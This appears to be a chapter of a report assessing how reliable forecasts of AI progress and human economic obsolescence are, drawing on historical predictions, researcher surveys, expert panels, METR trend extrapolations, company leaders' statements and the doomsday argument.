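Superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this is only a weak reason to think their figure is too low. Someone can be wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

Even a correct estimate of extinction risk would not be an estimate of the chance of obsolescence, because people could die out while AI systems still depended on them. But if AI systems killed everyone in 2080 and kept operating without them, humans would have been economically obsolete before they died.

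## How far forecasts of human obsolescence can be trusted

Forecasters have predicted dates for human obsolescence since at least the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The table lists his forecast with later ones.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026 |
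|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | People have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Late, though he allowed until 2030 |
| Moravec, 1993 | Reptile-like general-purpose robots | 2000s | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots that reason as well as people | 2030s | Open |
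| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | 2045 | Open |

Every forecast whose date has passed was too early, some by much more than others. Simon's twenty-year forecast is already off by 41 years. Vinge's thirty-year forecast would be off by five years if superhuman intelligence arrived in 2028.

A forecaster can also predict the right event but get the date badly wrong. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Moravec wrongly expected robots to become good at moving and seeing before they could reason like people. By 2026 AI was solving famous mathematical problems, while robots still had trouble picking up fragile objects.

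Kurzweil has made enough short-range predictions for others to assess his accuracy. He judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated far fewer of them correct, and later judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 clearly wrong.

### Studies of earlier forecasts

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also collected predictions of human-level AI and found that forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this "moving horizon" bias in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, though they warn that the dataset was small.

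In recent forecasts, the predicted arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has moved closer instead of staying about the same number of years away. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, 50 years away. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists later medians of 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, only eight years away. Surveys and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does so only a little, because everyone who makes these forecasts reads about the same new AI systems.

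Long-range forecasts of other technologies have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later found that fewer than half had appeared by then, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Politics is harder to forecast. Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

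Human obsolescence depends on both computing and politics. Kahn and Wiener's success is a reason to take trends in computing seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether governments will let machines replace judges.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2020, many forecasters have made the opposite mistake to Simon's, expecting AI to progress more slowly than it has. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train a model comparable to a human brain, then projected when somebody could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2052. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. By 2026 she expected AI to matter more than people in its own supply chain by mid-2032, which is a different milestone but hardly an easier one to reach.

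AI researchers' forecasts were further off on mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI did so in 2026. Todd's own forecast was no better, since he gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent that September.

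Results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly an AI weakness can shrink. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the rules for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. A forecast made in March that people would stay necessary because machines could not do such tasks would therefore have needed a different justification within eight months. However, the test does not measure whether machines could run factories or replace people as customers and voters, so even a perfect score would not show that people were obsolete.

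Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has not been one. The recent underestimates were mostly about what AI can do, so they don't show that forecasters have also underestimated how fast it will replace people.

Forecasters' accuracy over one year may not show whose predictions for the next fifty are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose typical member expected human-level AI by 2040. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly close to the results. But members who expected human-level AI soon were about as accurate as those who expected it much later, so the results gave little reason to prefer either view.

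### Surveys and the wording of questions

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A much larger series of surveys has since covered researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 of these researchers, collected in October 2023.

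Some researchers were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others were asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
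|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap of 69 years in the 2023 survey is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. It may be that the researchers who answered about occupations had first been thinking about surgeons, lorry drivers and whichever job they expected to be automated last. Judging by the answers about tasks, AI researchers expect economic obsolescence to be feasible well within a lifetime, but the answers about occupations suggest they expect it ten years after this forecast ends in 2106.

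Forecasts also depend on the form in which researchers are asked to answer. Some had to give the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and their combined answer for every task was 17 years away. Others had to give the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. Each person gave only three points, so analysts have to choose which curve to fit to them and how to combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses how much judgement these steps involve.

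Wording can have an even larger effect on estimates of unlikely events. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among people who answered with a percentage and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X".

Forecasts also depend on whom researchers ask. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, but only 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own work. Anthropic's staff know the technology better, but they also chose to work on it, and many own shares whose value depends on its success. Their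 jobs may also be easier to automate than other workers' jobs.

### Expert panels and prediction markets

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that repeatedly asks AI experts and superforecasters similar questions. In the spring of 2026 it asked them about an AI product that could outperform a strong professional (better than 90 per cent of their peers) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The product could cost up to five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

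These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. If it does happen this century, the experts gave a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. An even chance overall requires 62.5 per cent on that scale (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which their forecast would reach in about 2057, about seven years later than the headline date of 2050.

The panel has also underestimated short-term progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

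Prediction markets react faster than surveys and reward accuracy with money, but few people will tie up money for decades to bet on 2060. Markets also need questions that someone can settle. Sarma and colleagues think this leads markets to forecast earlier dates, because a precise test is usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind it.

### Extrapolating trends

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can at least argue from data. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. To predict from this when software engineering will be automated, a forecaster has to choose the task length AI must reach and assume a growth rate.

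In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required task length from three years of work to one, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If a working year is 2,000 hours and AI could manage three-hour tasks in the spring of 2026, the old figures imply 11 doublings, ending in the spring of 2031, and the new ones imply 9.4, ending in the middle of 2029. Both dates would be earlier if the doublings sped up.

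Eli Lifland and his co-authors admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, they are twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five times after eighteen months. This speedup is closer to what the forecast is about, but harder to measure than success on a fixed set of tasks.

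A single new estimate can move these forecasts a long way. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though it said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. The forecasters were right to take METR's estimate into account, but a date that can move by a year or more in three months is not a firm basis for plans.

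### What company leaders expect

Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis's definition of AGI is more demanding, since it requires the full range of human abilities. Moving-horizon bias cannot explain Legg's date, because in 2011 he was already predicting human-level AI for about 2028.

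Such leaders see unreleased models, but they also need investors to believe in rapid progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions, had settled only five by September, and four of those were wrong. The wrong ones included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 suggestion that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025. AI had reached that share at one software company by April 2026.

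Todd judges the leaders' forecasts less harshly. He finds that what they said would happen within six months usually took between six and eighteen months. That is a good record for this subject, but the forecasts were about products their own companies were building, so it is little help in judging what they say about society in 2050.

### How the choice of milestone moves the date

| Milestone | Source of forecast | Date |
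|---|---|---|
| AI researcher better than the best people | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI by Metaculus's criteria | Metaculus users, early 2026 | About 2033 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2047 |
| Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
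| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2116 |

Part of this spread comes from asking different people in different years, but the milestones are also far apart. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Sarma and colleagues separate the arrival of a capability from its wide use and its effects on society. So a computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

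None of these milestones is obsolescence in the political sense, and only the two from Grace and colleagues cover all human work. A forecaster who goes from "AGI by 2033" to "humans obsolete by 2033" has added several predictions about robots, firms and governments, each of which could fail. If there were four, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true by that date given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent. Each chance would rise with a later date, so a forecast for 2106 can be much more likely to come true than one for 2035.

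### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree even about events that are easy to define. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 account of the panel's early results, gives 60 per cent as the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less, though all of them had access to much the same evidence.

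In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction and on jobs, optimists and pessimists about AI disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of AI and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

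Values played a larger part in an argument between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, reconstructed from separate interviews. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the economy would adjust without government help, which evidence could settle. They also disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the disruption, which depends partly on values.

Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and they may leave out their real reasons in conversation. But the finding fits earlier work in which small groups of opposing experts discussed AI risk for months and their views barely converged. If people agree on the facts about today's AI but draw different conclusions, publishing more such facts will do little to reconcile them, and results on which their theories make different predictions would help more.

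### An argument from birth rank

One argument for a limit on humanity's future, usually called the doomsday argument, uses no facts about technology. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed it.

Imagine everyone who will ever live, lined up in order of birth. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so someone born today is at about place 117 billion. Call this number *P*. Suppose that this place is typical, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the line. It then has a 10 per cent chance of being in the last tenth, a 20 per cent chance of being in the last fifth, and so on. If human births end within the next *N*, the line has at most *N* + *P* places, and today's births are in the last *N*/(*N* + *P*) of it. The chance of this is

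N/(N + P)

At about 130 million births a year, roughly 10 billion people will be born by 2106. The chance that births end by then is 10/(10 + 117), or about 8 per cent. The same formula gives an even chance that they end within the next 117 billion births, which would take about 900 years at the present rate.

The result depends on whom one counts, and there is no agreed way to choose. If one counts only the 10 billion or so people born since about 1940, perhaps because earlier people could not have worried about nuclear war or AI, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Counting earlier human species would lower it.

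Another objection is that people know much more about their situation than just their place in the line. An astronomer who saw an asteroid coming would reject the 8 per cent figure, and so should someone who knew that humanity had just become safe from every known threat. The formula is at best a starting point for someone with no other evidence.

Some philosophers reject even that, because they count one's own existence as evidence for a larger total population. Suppose the number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. Being the 117 billionth person is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so the argument makes that total 1,000 times more likely. But on these philosophers' view, one's existence favors the larger total by the same factor, because it offers 1,000 times as many chances to exist. The two effects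 cancel, and the odds return to even. Bostrom objects that this reasoning would make people almost certain of any theory that implied an enormous population, before anyone had tested it.

Even if the argument works, it does not distinguish extinction from replacement. Human births would end if a plague killed everyone or if all parents chose to have digital or posthuman children. If those children count as human, humanity would continue. The argument also does not cover the kinds of obsolescence that most forecasters have in mind, because machines could do all the work and make all the decisions in 2106 while people still had 130 million babies a year.
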